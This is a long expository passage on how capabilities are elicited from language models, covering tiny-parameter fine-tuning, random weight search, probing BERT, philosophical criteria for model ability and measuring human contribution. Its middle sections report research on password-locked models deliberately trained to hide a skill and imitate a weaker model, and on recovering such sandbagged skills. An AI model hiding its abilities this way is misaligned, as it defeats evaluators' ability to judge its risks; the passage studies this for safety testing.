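Learning an answer format can make teaching look like elicitation. If a trainer wants every reply to begin "The answer is", a model learns this within a few examples, and its loss drops quickly whether or not it can solve the problems. This can make the returns fall at first, as they do in elicitation, even when the skill is being taught. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

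### Training a handful of numbers

A simpler way to limit the information is to train only a small part of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained a small random subset of the parameters, or weights, and left the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

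At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. They probably hold much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would give 200 bits. The 200-bit figure is rough because their estimate is for whole models that learned facts, and a few parameters trained for one task may behave differently.

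Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. Mostly using post-trained Qwen2.5 models, they trained a short list of numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and used them to adjust each weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma \Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big) V^{\top}$$

Here U, Σ and V come from the matrix itself and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed, so training only sets how much of each random mixture to add. Many weight matrices can share the same list of amounts.

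Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on the school-level word problems of GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. The training set has about 7,500 problems, so these numbers can store less than a thirtieth of a bit per problem and cannot be a list of solutions.

Supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to fit every token of a solution, including incidental wording, and that a tiny update can't hold that much. Reinforcement learning supplies only a verdict on each attempt. Four attempts per problem over three passes produce at most 90,000 bits of verdicts, and nearly all of that information must be discarded if the result fits into 208 bits. The number of bits a skill seems to need therefore depends partly on the training method.

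The improvement may also be smaller than the headline figure. In another set of tests in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% after training just 13 numbers. The set-ups differed, and some of the 15 points gained in the first test may have come from learning how to present an answer. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. Qwen2.5-Math, the closest to a base model in these tests, needed 392 numbers for a similar share.

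Morris and colleagues add that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems, which could explain why Qwen models needed smaller updates than Llama models. The low bit count would then still suggest that what the update brought out was already in the weights, but this might be memorized solutions more than problem-solving skill.

### Guessing at better weights

Instead of ordinary training, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all of a model's weights, tested the altered model on a few problems, and repeated this many times. They then kept the best altered models and combined their answers by voting. The random numbers contain no information about the task, so the method adds task information only through the choice of which models to keep. Keeping 50 out of 5,000 supplies at most about 400 bits.

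This method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of computation, in both base and post-trained models with 500 million to 8 billion weights. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of random changes that improved a model grew steadily with its size. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others, so they were not simply repairing a generally faulty model.

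Gan and Isola reproduced the effect with a small network that continues curves. After they trained it on a mixture of waves and lines, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, some of which followed a given straight line well. Without training, small random changes hardly altered the output and none brought it close to the line, so random search found good weights only after training.

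The explanation is disputed, though. Gan and Isola call the altered models "task experts" that lie thickly around the original weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports similar and sometimes larger gains from random changes to the model's output scores, again followed by selection and voting. The original weights may therefore be enough to produce the gains, without any hidden experts nearby. Gan and Isola also attribute part of their gains to better formatting. Under either explanation, the selection supplies few bits, which is what matters for telling elicitation from teaching.

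### Models with a locked skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid a skill they knew a model had, which none of the experiments above did. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of Pythia-1B. The skill was certainly still in the weights, because the password brought it out. The researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

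Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice exam MMLU took a few hundred. This is consistent with the number of demonstrations needed depending on how much information each one carries, since a written program can carry hundreds of bits and a choice among four options carries at most two. Counting examples instead of bits would make the exam skill look much more deeply hidden than the programming skill, though part of the difference may come from short answers being easier to memorise.

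Training on one locked skill also unlocked others, including some behind different passwords. This is strong evidence of elicitation, since demonstrations of one skill can hardly have taught another. Reinforcement learning often unlocked skills too when no good demonstrations were available but someone could judge the model's attempts.

Recovery was sometimes incomplete. On a task that required explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, the model fine-tuned on reference explanations still performed well below its level with the password. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, brought the locked models above Llama's own level but not up to their full ability. A tester who stopped there would have underestimated the models' existing skill.

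Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared more methods and built a stronger lock using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind a skill. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill under both kinds of lock. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill under the stronger lock. In a forum summary of the paper, the team ranks fine-tuning first, says solved examples and prefilling work "okay", and calls steering ineffective.

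Later work has reduced the number of demonstrations needed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. On a 24-billion-weight Mistral model, four demonstrations with this method worked better than 16 with full fine-tuning. Adjusting randomly chosen heads gave inconsistent gains and often made performance worse. With very few demonstrations, full fine-tuning gave widely varying results between runs, so one failed attempt is poor evidence that a skill is absent.

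Locked models also show that the number of bits needed to bring out a skill depends on the method. Suppose the password is 12 random, case-sensitive letters and digits. Specifying it takes 12 × log₂ 62, or about 71 bits. Someone who had to guess it would never succeed, and might conclude that no prompt works. Fine-tuning on one demonstration could still bring out the skill.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to ordinary base models. Greenblatt and colleagues created their locks by fine-tuning, and a lock added with a little training may be unusually easy to remove with a little more. They found broadly similar results when they trained models from scratch with the lock built in, which reduces this worry somewhat.

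### Facts from an untrained network

Locked models test whether a method can find an existing skill. A good method should also find nothing when the model lacks the skill, but Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that automatic prompt search can fail this check.

Zhong and colleagues worked with BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing text. Earlier researchers had measured its knowledge with sentences such as "Dante was born in" followed by a blank. Better prompts drew out more correct answers, so researchers began to search for them by computer, using known facts as training data. One program, AutoPrompt, searched for useful tokens and produced strings such as "badminton pieces internationally representing" for a person's citizenship. Zhong and colleagues' own program, OptiPrompt, dropped words and adjusted the input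 vectors that normally represent them. Five such vectors contain 3,840 numbers, which can store plenty of information from the training data.

The facts followed patterns, even though the training and test facts did not overlap and learning where Dante was born should not help predict where John Donne was born. In the training data, 72% of the answers about continents were "Antarctica". Organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, and the name "Chevrolet Impala" includes the manufacturer. Zhong and colleagues gave the training facts to naive Bayes, a simple word-counting program with no language model, and compared it with the prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

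| Method | Capitals | Many subjects, one answer each | Several answers possible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no language model | 0.3 | 28.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 |
| BERT, handwritten prompts | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| BERT, AutoPrompt | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| BERT, OptiPrompt | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 |

For capitals, the training facts were useless for guessing the answers, and the optimised prompts did worse than the handwritten ones. All of the optimised prompts' gains came from the other kinds of fact, where word counting alone got more than a fifth of the answers right. This fits the explanation that the gains came from the training facts, but doesn't prove it.

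Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the same search on networks with random weights, which contain no learned facts. The search still found prompts that produced a non-trivial number of correct answers. Those answers must have come from the search's training data through the prompt, and the network only decoded them.

They also separated the test facts that such controls could predict from the rest. OptiPrompt beat the earlier methods on both groups, so it was probably better both at drawing out BERT's knowledge and at learning from the training facts. A prompt that a program has fitted to hundreds of answers may well contain some of the knowledge it seems to draw out, whereas two typed labels are too short to contain a French vocabulary.

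### What a small update can hold

How much a low bit count proves depends on how many bits it would take to teach the skill from scratch. Nobody could explain arithmetic and the English of word problems in 26 bytes, so most of what the trained Qwen model does with a word problem must have already been in the model. By contrast, no model can know a secret alphabet in advance, but a key that pairs each of 26 letters with another takes at most log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. The same 26 bytes, stored as thirteen 16-bit numbers, could in principle hold two such keys.

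In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector for each layer of a model and added it to the model's internal state, with the same vector for every input. They argue that because this change is the same for every question, whatever makes the answers differ must come from the original model. Across 18 models, three of them base models, and 17 tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method whose effect can vary with the input, reached 74.5%. On one of the models, LoRA trained 9.2 million parameters, while the vectors had only 40,000.

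Gröger and colleagues checked this argument on intermediate versions of OLMo 2, a base model with 7 billion weights. When the base model had trained on 9 billion tokens, the vectors already raised its accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. The vectors differed most clearly from LoRA when the researchers trained the model to write in 42 non-Latin scripts. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 scripts and the vectors with 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the vectors succeeded with 38 to 41. It seems that LoRA could teach the early model to use the scripts, while the vectors worked only once the base model had learned to write them.

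However, the tasks also included a cipher that changes a word's first letter and a table of arbitrary word pairs. The model could not have learned either one in pretraining, yet training the vectors taught it both about as well as LoRA did. Gröger and colleagues conclude that in these cases the base model supplied the ability to use a table and the training supplied the table. The wug prompt worked in much the same way, except that the person's definitions took the place of the vectors.

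This weakens Gröger and colleagues' proposed rule, which treats a skill as already present if a constant vector brings it out on inputs outside the training data. A cipher key that covers the alphabet also works on new words, so the rule would probably count the cipher as a skill the model already had. A constant vector, like a small bit count, limits what training can have added but doesn't show that it added nothing.

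Comparing models with different training histories gives firmer evidence. If training that supplies only a few bits of information brings out a skill in one model, but fails on an earlier version or on a model never trained on the subject, the difference must come from what the first model had already learned. Some skills can be observed more directly. For example, base models solve some mathematics problems at least once in 256 tries.

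We may learn little about prompts even from a clear fine-tuning result. Gröger and colleagues also measured how solved examples in a prompt change a model's internal state. Those changes depended more on the particular input than LoRA's did, and the part that stayed constant across inputs pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to LoRA's. So there may be no short prompt that brings out a skill, even if a few bits of training do.

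## When an undisplayed ability counts as the model's own

Measuring how much help a model needs doesn't settle whether an ability was its own. Two people can agree on how many bits a prompt supplies and how far it raises a score, and still disagree about whether the model could already do the task. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for "could", and these give different answers on cases like the following:

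- With "Okay" as a fixed opening, Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight base model solves 78% of a set of competition problems, up from 42%.
- With the steps of column addition written out in the prompt, Codex can add long numbers. When the steps contain a consistent error, it almost always fails.
- A base model writes a correct proof once in a thousand samples. (This case is invented.)

### Any prompt that works

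The writer who counted how many GPT-3 outputs it took to find a good poem also argued that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but can't prove that it doesn't. A tester should therefore ask whether any prompt works, not whether a particular one does. The writer compared testing a model to giving a child an intelligence test. A child who is bored, frightened or annoyed with the examiner can easily fail, but hardly any child does well by accident.

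Critics collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong when they asked them through a text-adventure game. The game's developers had trained the model further on game stories. When someone gave the same questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly.

This rule is sound advice about failures, but to be a criterion of ability it must also work in reverse, so that a model has an ability whenever some prompt brings it out. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that machine-learning researchers normally assume something like this. As they put it, a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions.

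The "Okay" cue meets this standard, but so do the addition prompt and any other prompt that spells out a method. Qiu and colleagues' hand-designed transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. By the any-prompt criterion, it has every computable skill, although its weights contain none of the methods. Trained models are much less reliable, but as they get better at following long instructions, they come closer to having every skill by this criterion, and saying that a model has a particular skill means less. The criterion would not distinguish a model that has learned chemistry from one that can only follow a chemistry textbook in its prompt.

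A defender could limit what the prompt may contain, allowing two tokens that stay the same for 500 problems but not a textbook. It is not obvious where to draw the line between them, and length alone is a poor guide. A short cipher key supplies everything specific to the cipher, while a long passage of encouragement may supply almost nothing.

Dropping the word "reliably" makes the criterion weaker still. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. It has some chance of writing any text, so if one success were enough, it would count as able to do everything. With Qwen3's vocabulary, UNIFORM would produce a particular two-token answer about once in 23 billion tries, and a particular 200-token proof about once in 2^3,400 tries.

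This comparison helps with the proof that appears once in a thousand samples. Picking it out supplies only 10 bits, so even if many different proofs would be acceptable, the model must have contributed a great deal that UNIFORM lacks. But the model still fails in the other 999 samples. Harding and Sharadin note that there is a sense of "can" in which anything that has happened could happen, so a beginner who hits the bullseye could hit it. But people who ask whether someone can play darts usually want to know whether that person can hit the target reliably.

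### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin's own proposal adapts the old idea that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may fail in bad light and still have the skill. He may also score perfectly without it, because he has memorised these particular vases or is sorting them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

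To rule out such coincidences, they add a condition to the any-prompt criterion. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

"Directed at the task" takes the place of trying. It doesn't require the model to have intentions, since a tester can check for it by changing the input in two ways:

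1. If the tester makes a change that matters to the task, the output should change.
2. If the tester makes a change that doesn't matter to the task, the output should stay the same.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. Now suppose we tell the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The answer is still right, but it won't change when 23 becomes 24. If we instead ask for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by luck, but rewording the prompt will probably change the answer. A model that attempts addition but never carries would get some sums wrong, though its answers would still depend on the numbers in the right way.

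In Harding and Sharadin's testing procedure, evaluators give the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that weren't attempts to answer. If the remaining outputs reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result means little if the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. Everything else is a background condition, like the lighting in Kevin's room, including the prompt, the temperature, the sampling rule and the program that splits text into tokens. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. If a company always wrapped Codex in the addition prompt,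 it would make sense to evaluate the two together.

Under the proposal, a prompting strategy can be any function that turns a question into a text, and each model should get the one that suits it best. The requirement that the model try is meant to exclude prompts that give away the answer, but it only works if the tester alters the text that the model receives. Suppose a program adds the numbers and then prompts the model to repeat 57. If the question changes to 24 + 34, the program will write 58, and the model's output will change as it would if the model were adding. Harding and Sharadin's examples avoid this problem because they change one number in the prompt and leave the rest alone.

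By this criterion, Olmo probably has the ability that the "Okay" cue brings out, though Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold for reliability. They distinguish prompts that make a model try from prompts that help its attempts succeed, and they place solved examples mostly in the first group and step-by-step reasoning in the second. The cue seems to do both. When Olmo only restates the question, it isn't attempting an answer, but when it writes "Answer" and guesses, the guess may well depend on the numbers in the problem and so count as a failed attempt. Either way, Olmo usually succeeds when given the cue.

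The addition prompt is harder to classify. Codex might be adding, or it might be following whatever procedure the prompt contains. Harding and Sharadin advise finding a change that distinguishes such explanations. The faulty steps in Zhou and colleagues' prompts do this, and Codex's failures with them suggest that it was following a procedure. But Harding and Sharadin also say that testers should consider only inputs the model could meet in the setting they care about. If the prompt always contains correct steps, both explanations lead to the same outputs, and it is hard to deny that Codex can add in that setting.

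Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. A good batter can hit home runs but may be unable to hit one off the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to the settings where people use models. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who sells only vases he has memorised, he can detect forgeries there, though he can't in general. Conversely, we can break vases in general, but not one wrapped in enough padding. Similarly, a perfect filter would leave a model's general ability to produce harmful outputs intact, but the model and filter together would lack that ability.

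How to interpret the rare proof depends on the other 999 samples. If they were all failed attempts at a proof, the model is unreliable and lacks the ability. If they were lists of further exercises, the testing procedure would discard them, leaving one attempt and one success. Pass@1 would be 0.1% in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model that is bad at proofs from one that seldom writes them. More samples, or a prompt that makes attempts more common, could show which explanation is right.

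Post-trained models provide a real example of models that rarely attempt a task. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences makes a model much less likely to try to write hate speech but doesn't change how often it succeeds when it does try.

A well-known objection concerns people who cannot try. Someone with a terror of heights might climb the ladder if she tried, but be unable to make herself try. A model trained so thoroughly that no prompt made it attempt hate speech would pose the same problem. Harding and Sharadin say they could answer by requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by the action's probability. An opening that the model writes 14% of the time is then easily available, while one with a probability of 0.0000005 is barely available. This makes ability a matter of degree again, because someone must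 decide how probable an action has to be to count as available.

### Competence and performance

Linguists separate ability from behaviour in a different way. Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of the grammar, from performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Tiredness, distraction and limits on memory can impair performance. Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking how we can know whether a machine's strange errors reflect a deep or a superficial difference from humans.

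*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) proposed a way to identify a language model's competence. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A tester can read those probabilities directly, or can quote the words in a prompt and ask what comes next. The second method also requires the skill of answering questions about language.

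Hu and Levy compared the direct measurement with three styles of question on six models. The tasks included 395 pairs of sentences with different endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and 735 pairs that differed in a point of grammar. The direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The two methods agreed less as the tasks and questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. Models also did better when asked which of two sentences was better English than when asked about each sentence alone.

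Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question can't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The evidence is limited, since none of the prompts contained solved examples and five of the six models were instruction-trained. But the point matters most for base models, which often fail to answer in the required form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, in which the model must work out where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. A base model that can't format its answer correctly may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending.

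*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) challenges the use of probabilities to measure linguistic knowledge. A correct sentence about an unusual topic can also be less probable than a common mistake. Hu and Levy avoid much of this problem by comparing nearly identical sentences.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. In a passage that Hu and Levy discuss, Katzir argues that when a model fails, "it is their competence that is at fault". People often stumble over a sentence such as "The letter the lawyer the client hired wrote arrived", but understand it when they reread it. They know the grammar, but the sentence overloads their memory. Katzir holds that more time doesn't help a language model. GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, misread a sentence of this kind and did no better when told to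 think longer.

This is wrong as a general claim about time. Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" helped because it let models do more computation before answering. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives a clearer example, because the prompt stays the same. Huginn, an experimental model, can repeat part of its internal processing any number of times before it produces a word. One test sentence describes someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. Huginn gave "jars" the higher probability after few repetitions, but switched to "glow sticks" after more.

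However, part of Katzir's argument still holds. A model's weights and the preceding text determine its next-token probabilities, so its failures can't be blamed on a temporary condition such as tiredness. If Olmo tends to begin with "Answer" and guess, it learned that tendency. One could say that a pupil who solves problems only when a teacher says "show your working" lacks part of the skill, namely knowing when to work carefully.

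Whether that is fair depends on which skill the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of "auxiliary factors", which can make a model fail but aren't part of the competence. Task demands are extra requirements, such as answering questions about grammar. Computational bottlenecks leave the model too little processing for the problem. In mechanistic interference, one process inside the network disrupts another that would have given the right answer.

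A requirement counts as auxiliary only if it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the skill being tested. An earlier study found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When a later researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. Knowing what an experimenter wants isn't part of knowing grammar, so the examples made the comparison fairer.

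Other cases are disputed. Language models can solve puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters, but they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. One group of researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Both groups accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy.

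Interference is the hardest kind to detect from outside. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2) found that a network could develop a general method for these sums while answers it had memorised earlier still caused errors on new ones. Later training removed the memorised answers. Anyone judging by test scores alone would have dated the ability too late. Millière considers cases like this closer to Chomsky's distinction than the gap Hu and Levy measured is, because the competing processes are inside the model.

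On this account, the "Okay" cue mostly removes an auxiliary factor. Wang and colleagues' experiment with mixed answers supports this, since the base model did as well as the trained model when it continued from an opening the trained model had written. The base model's difficulty with openings therefore seems to be separate from its ability to solve the problems.

The addition prompt spares Codex from counting positions, which is plausibly an auxiliary demand. But the prompt also explains when to carry, which is necessary for adding long numbers. If "ideal conditions" could include such explanations, competence would mean no more than the any-prompt criterion does. Codex's score with the prompt therefore shows competence at following steps and adding digits, but does not show whether Codex already had a working method for long sums.

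When a model rarely produces a correct proof, reading its failed attempts would help show whether the ability is its own. If many of them contain the right argument but slip in the arithmetic, they resemble the errors of a competent person. If they have nothing in common with the successful proof, there is little reason to call them failures of performance.

### Having an ability and being able to acquire one

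In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes two senses in which someone may be a potential knower. A child is a potential knower of grammar because humans can learn it, but she has to change before she can use it. An adult who has learned grammar but is thinking about something else is a potential knower in a stronger sense, since she can use it whenever she wishes, provided nothing external prevents her. Philosophers call these first and second potentiality. Aristotle's description of the adult is close to the conditional analysis, with wishing in place of trying.

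Before the cue, Olmo resembles the adult, since it can hardly have learned any mathematics from two tokens. The comparison is imperfect because Olmo has no wishes, and someone else has to prompt it to use the ability.

Codex follows the addition rules only while they are in its prompt, like a pupil reading them from a card. It doesn't retain them for the next prompt, whereas a child who has learned to carry keeps the skill. "Learning" is therefore a misleading word here, unless the prompt counts as part of the learner. Some philosophers count a notebook that a person always carries and consults as part of that person's memory. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this to a language model with stored notes and tools, and point out that the larger system may have a capacity that the model lacks. By that reasoning, Codex with a permanent addition prompt is a system that can add, even if Codex alone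 cannot.

First potentiality is too common to distinguish one model from another. A network with random weights has it for any skill that training could produce, just as an infant has it for any human language. Models differ in how much has to change before they display a skill. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, strictly speaking, but accept that a skill which appears after very little fine-tuning was probably there before. They suggest measuring how hard a skill is to elicit by the amount of computation required. Another measure is the amount of information required, and excess description length is one attempt to count it.

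A model that writes a correct proof once in a thousand samples doesn't clearly fit Aristotle's scheme. It can't use its knowledge at will, as the adult can, but unlike the child, it has already written a correct proof and could write another without further training. A novice archer may be a better comparison. She sometimes hits the target, and with practice she hits it more often without anyone showing her a new movement. Reinforcement learning on a base model often seems to work this way. Any success rate chosen as the point at which the archer or the model first has the skill would be arbitrary.

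### What different evaluators need to know

Someone testing a model for danger wants to know what a determined person could get out of it, so something close to the any-prompt criterion is appropriate. Missing a dangerous skill may do great harm, while overestimating one mostly leads to unnecessary precautions. Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to strong elicitation when they test for the most serious risks, so that a weak prompt doesn't hide a dangerous skill. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish have similar aims.

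Harding and Sharadin likewise let the required reliability depend on the ability. For some harmful outputs, it may be a concern if the model produces them in even a single situation. A success rate of one in a thousand can also be enough for someone misusing the model who can recognise a success. A program can easily make a thousand independent tries, which would include at least one success 63% of the time.

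Danger also depends on what the prompt contains. A person who already knows every step of a harmful procedure gains little from a model that needs to be told the steps. But one expert could write the prompt and thousands of novices could copy it. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware with a model's help even if the model can't make it itself.

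A company buying a model to sort film reviews needs to know how often the model gets them right with the company's own prompt, on the kind of reviews it receives. If most of those are of romantic comedies, most of the test reviews should be too. An ability that appears only after a week of searching for prompts is useless to a company that won't search, though it may be valuable to one with engineers who can.

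What a model produces on request can also differ from what it produces in normal use. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports such a gap for solutions that don't rely on cause and effect. When explicitly asked for them, three models produced them in 80 to 87% of trials, with 30 trials per model. The main study covered 300 ordinary storytelling and problem-solving trials. The researchers had not originally planned the explicit-request trials, which show that the models can produce such solutions but don't give a reliable rate. The ordinary trials matter more for choosing a writing tool, while the explicit requests matter more for finding out what the models have learned. Harding and Sharadin similarly recommend reporting how often a model tries a task as well as how well it does when it tries.

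The same difference of purpose affects how to compare models. HELM, a large set of evaluations, gives every model the same prompts because its designers regard prompts as user behaviour and don't want to reward a model for needing special wording. Harding and Sharadin object that one prompt can suit one model and handicap another. Each model should get its best prompt if the question is which has more skill, but if the question is which will serve people who type whatever comes to mind, HELM's method is closer to what they will experience.

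Whether an undisplayed ability counts depends partly on purpose. The purpose determines which prompts are fair, who checks the outputs and how often the model has to succeed. Other questions have the same answer whatever the purpose, such as whether Codex follows wrong steps as readily as right ones, or whether a cue works on problems that weren't used to find it. If a seller advertises the best of a thousand outputs to a customer who will read only one, the figure is misleading because it comes from a test under conditions the customer will never have, and the seller can't excuse it as a different concept of ability.

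## Measuring the human share

A buyer who knows how a seller tested a model may still want to know how much of the result came from the tester. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting information, comparing scores with and without the prompter, and replacing the prompter with another person or a program. These methods can give very different numbers for the same result because each leaves something out.

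### The prompt's share of the information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from the probability that a model gives to a finished text. (They are a different group from Xie, Liang and colleagues, who proposed the Bayesian account of prompting.) Let I(y) be the number of bits, −log₂ p(y), that the text y carries when the model has no prompt. Let I(y | x) be the number it carries when the model has the person's prompt x. The human contribution is the share of the bits that the prompt removes:

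$$\phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

Suppose a poem carries 400 bits without a prompt and 300 bits with one. The prompt makes this exact poem 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the human share is (400 − 300)/400, or 25%. The other 300 bits come from the model's sampling, which includes chance. In tests, raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, generally lowered the human share for the same prompt.

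To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 texts in each of four genres: news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They reduced each text to a summary, a title and, except for poems, a subject of a few words. A news article averaged 533 words, its summary 78 and its title 9. Models, most of them post-trained, then polished the original text or wrote a new one from the summary, the title or the subject. In every genre, polishing gave the highest human share, followed by writing from the summary, the title and the subject. When a model wrote a longer text from the same title, the human share fell because the title determined less of the text.

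The measure gave similar results on real conversations with ChatGPT. A request to rewrite the opening of a story in the second person scored 93%, while a request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 16%.

Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of examples, each a prompt with its output, and judged which example contained more human contribution. Their majority verdict matched the measure in 95.93% of pairs. The researchers had used only pairs whose measured shares differed by more than 10 percentage points, and most of the disagreements had gaps below 20 points, so agreement on closer pairs would presumably be lower. Counting the words in each prompt would probably have matched the annotators fairly well too, since a prompt that contains a whole article is much longer than one that contains a title.

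Xie and colleagues also estimate a minimum human share when the prompt is unknown. They assume that text from a prompted model has an average surprisal below a ceiling, which they set at about 0.55 per token for Llama 3. If a text averages 1.1 per token without a prompt, a prompt must have removed at least half of that, so the minimum share is 50%. On four test sets, a random human-written text scored higher than a random AI-written one about 96 to 99% of the time. But very predictable prose can score zero or less even if a person wrote it without a model.

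### A pasted page and a two-token cue

The human share measures how much information a person contributed, not how much intelligence. If someone pastes in an encyclopedia article and asks the model to repeat it, the human share approaches 100%, even if that person neither wrote nor understood the article. Pasted nonsense would score just as high. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that repetition has this effect and warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality.

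A short cue can have the opposite problem. Given the mathematics problem and the standard instructions, forcing the "Okay" opening that Wang and colleagues used on Olmo supplies about 2.8 bits. Even if each of the 6,700 tokens in an average answer carried only a tenth of a bit, the answer would carry about 670 bits. The cue's share would then be 0.4%, although it nearly doubles Olmo's accuracy.

The formula also leaves out anything the person does after the model writes its output. Someone who keeps the best of a hundred outputs contributes as much as 6.6 bits of selection, but the measured share is the same as if they had kept the first. Xie and colleagues note that editing, selecting and compiling outputs may be significant creative work, which matters in copyright disputes.

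### Splitting a score between two contributors

Another approach is to measure how much each contributor changes the result. The standard way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, from game theory. If the contributors join one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the score when they join. The order can affect this credit, so a contributor's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

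With a model M and a prompter P there are only two orders. Write v(M) for the model's score alone, v(P) for the prompter's score alone and v(MP) for their score together, and assume that the score is zero when neither takes part. Then

$$s_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(MP) - v(P)\,]$$

and the prompter's value s_P is whatever remains of v(MP).

Olmo scores 42 without the cue and 78 with it. If the prompter could solve none of the problems alone, the split depends on who is counted first. When the model is counted first, it gets 42 points and the prompter gets the other 36. When the prompter is counted first, the model gets all 78. Averaging the two orders gives the model 60 points and the prompter 18.

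Now suppose the prompter is a mathematics teacher who could solve 70% of the problems alone. When the teacher joins first, the model adds only 8 points. The table gives both results, along with a case where neither contributor scores anything alone.

| Model alone | Prompter alone | Together | Model's value | Prompter's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| 42 | 70 | 78 | 25 | 53 |
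| 0 | 0 | 78 | 39 | 39 |

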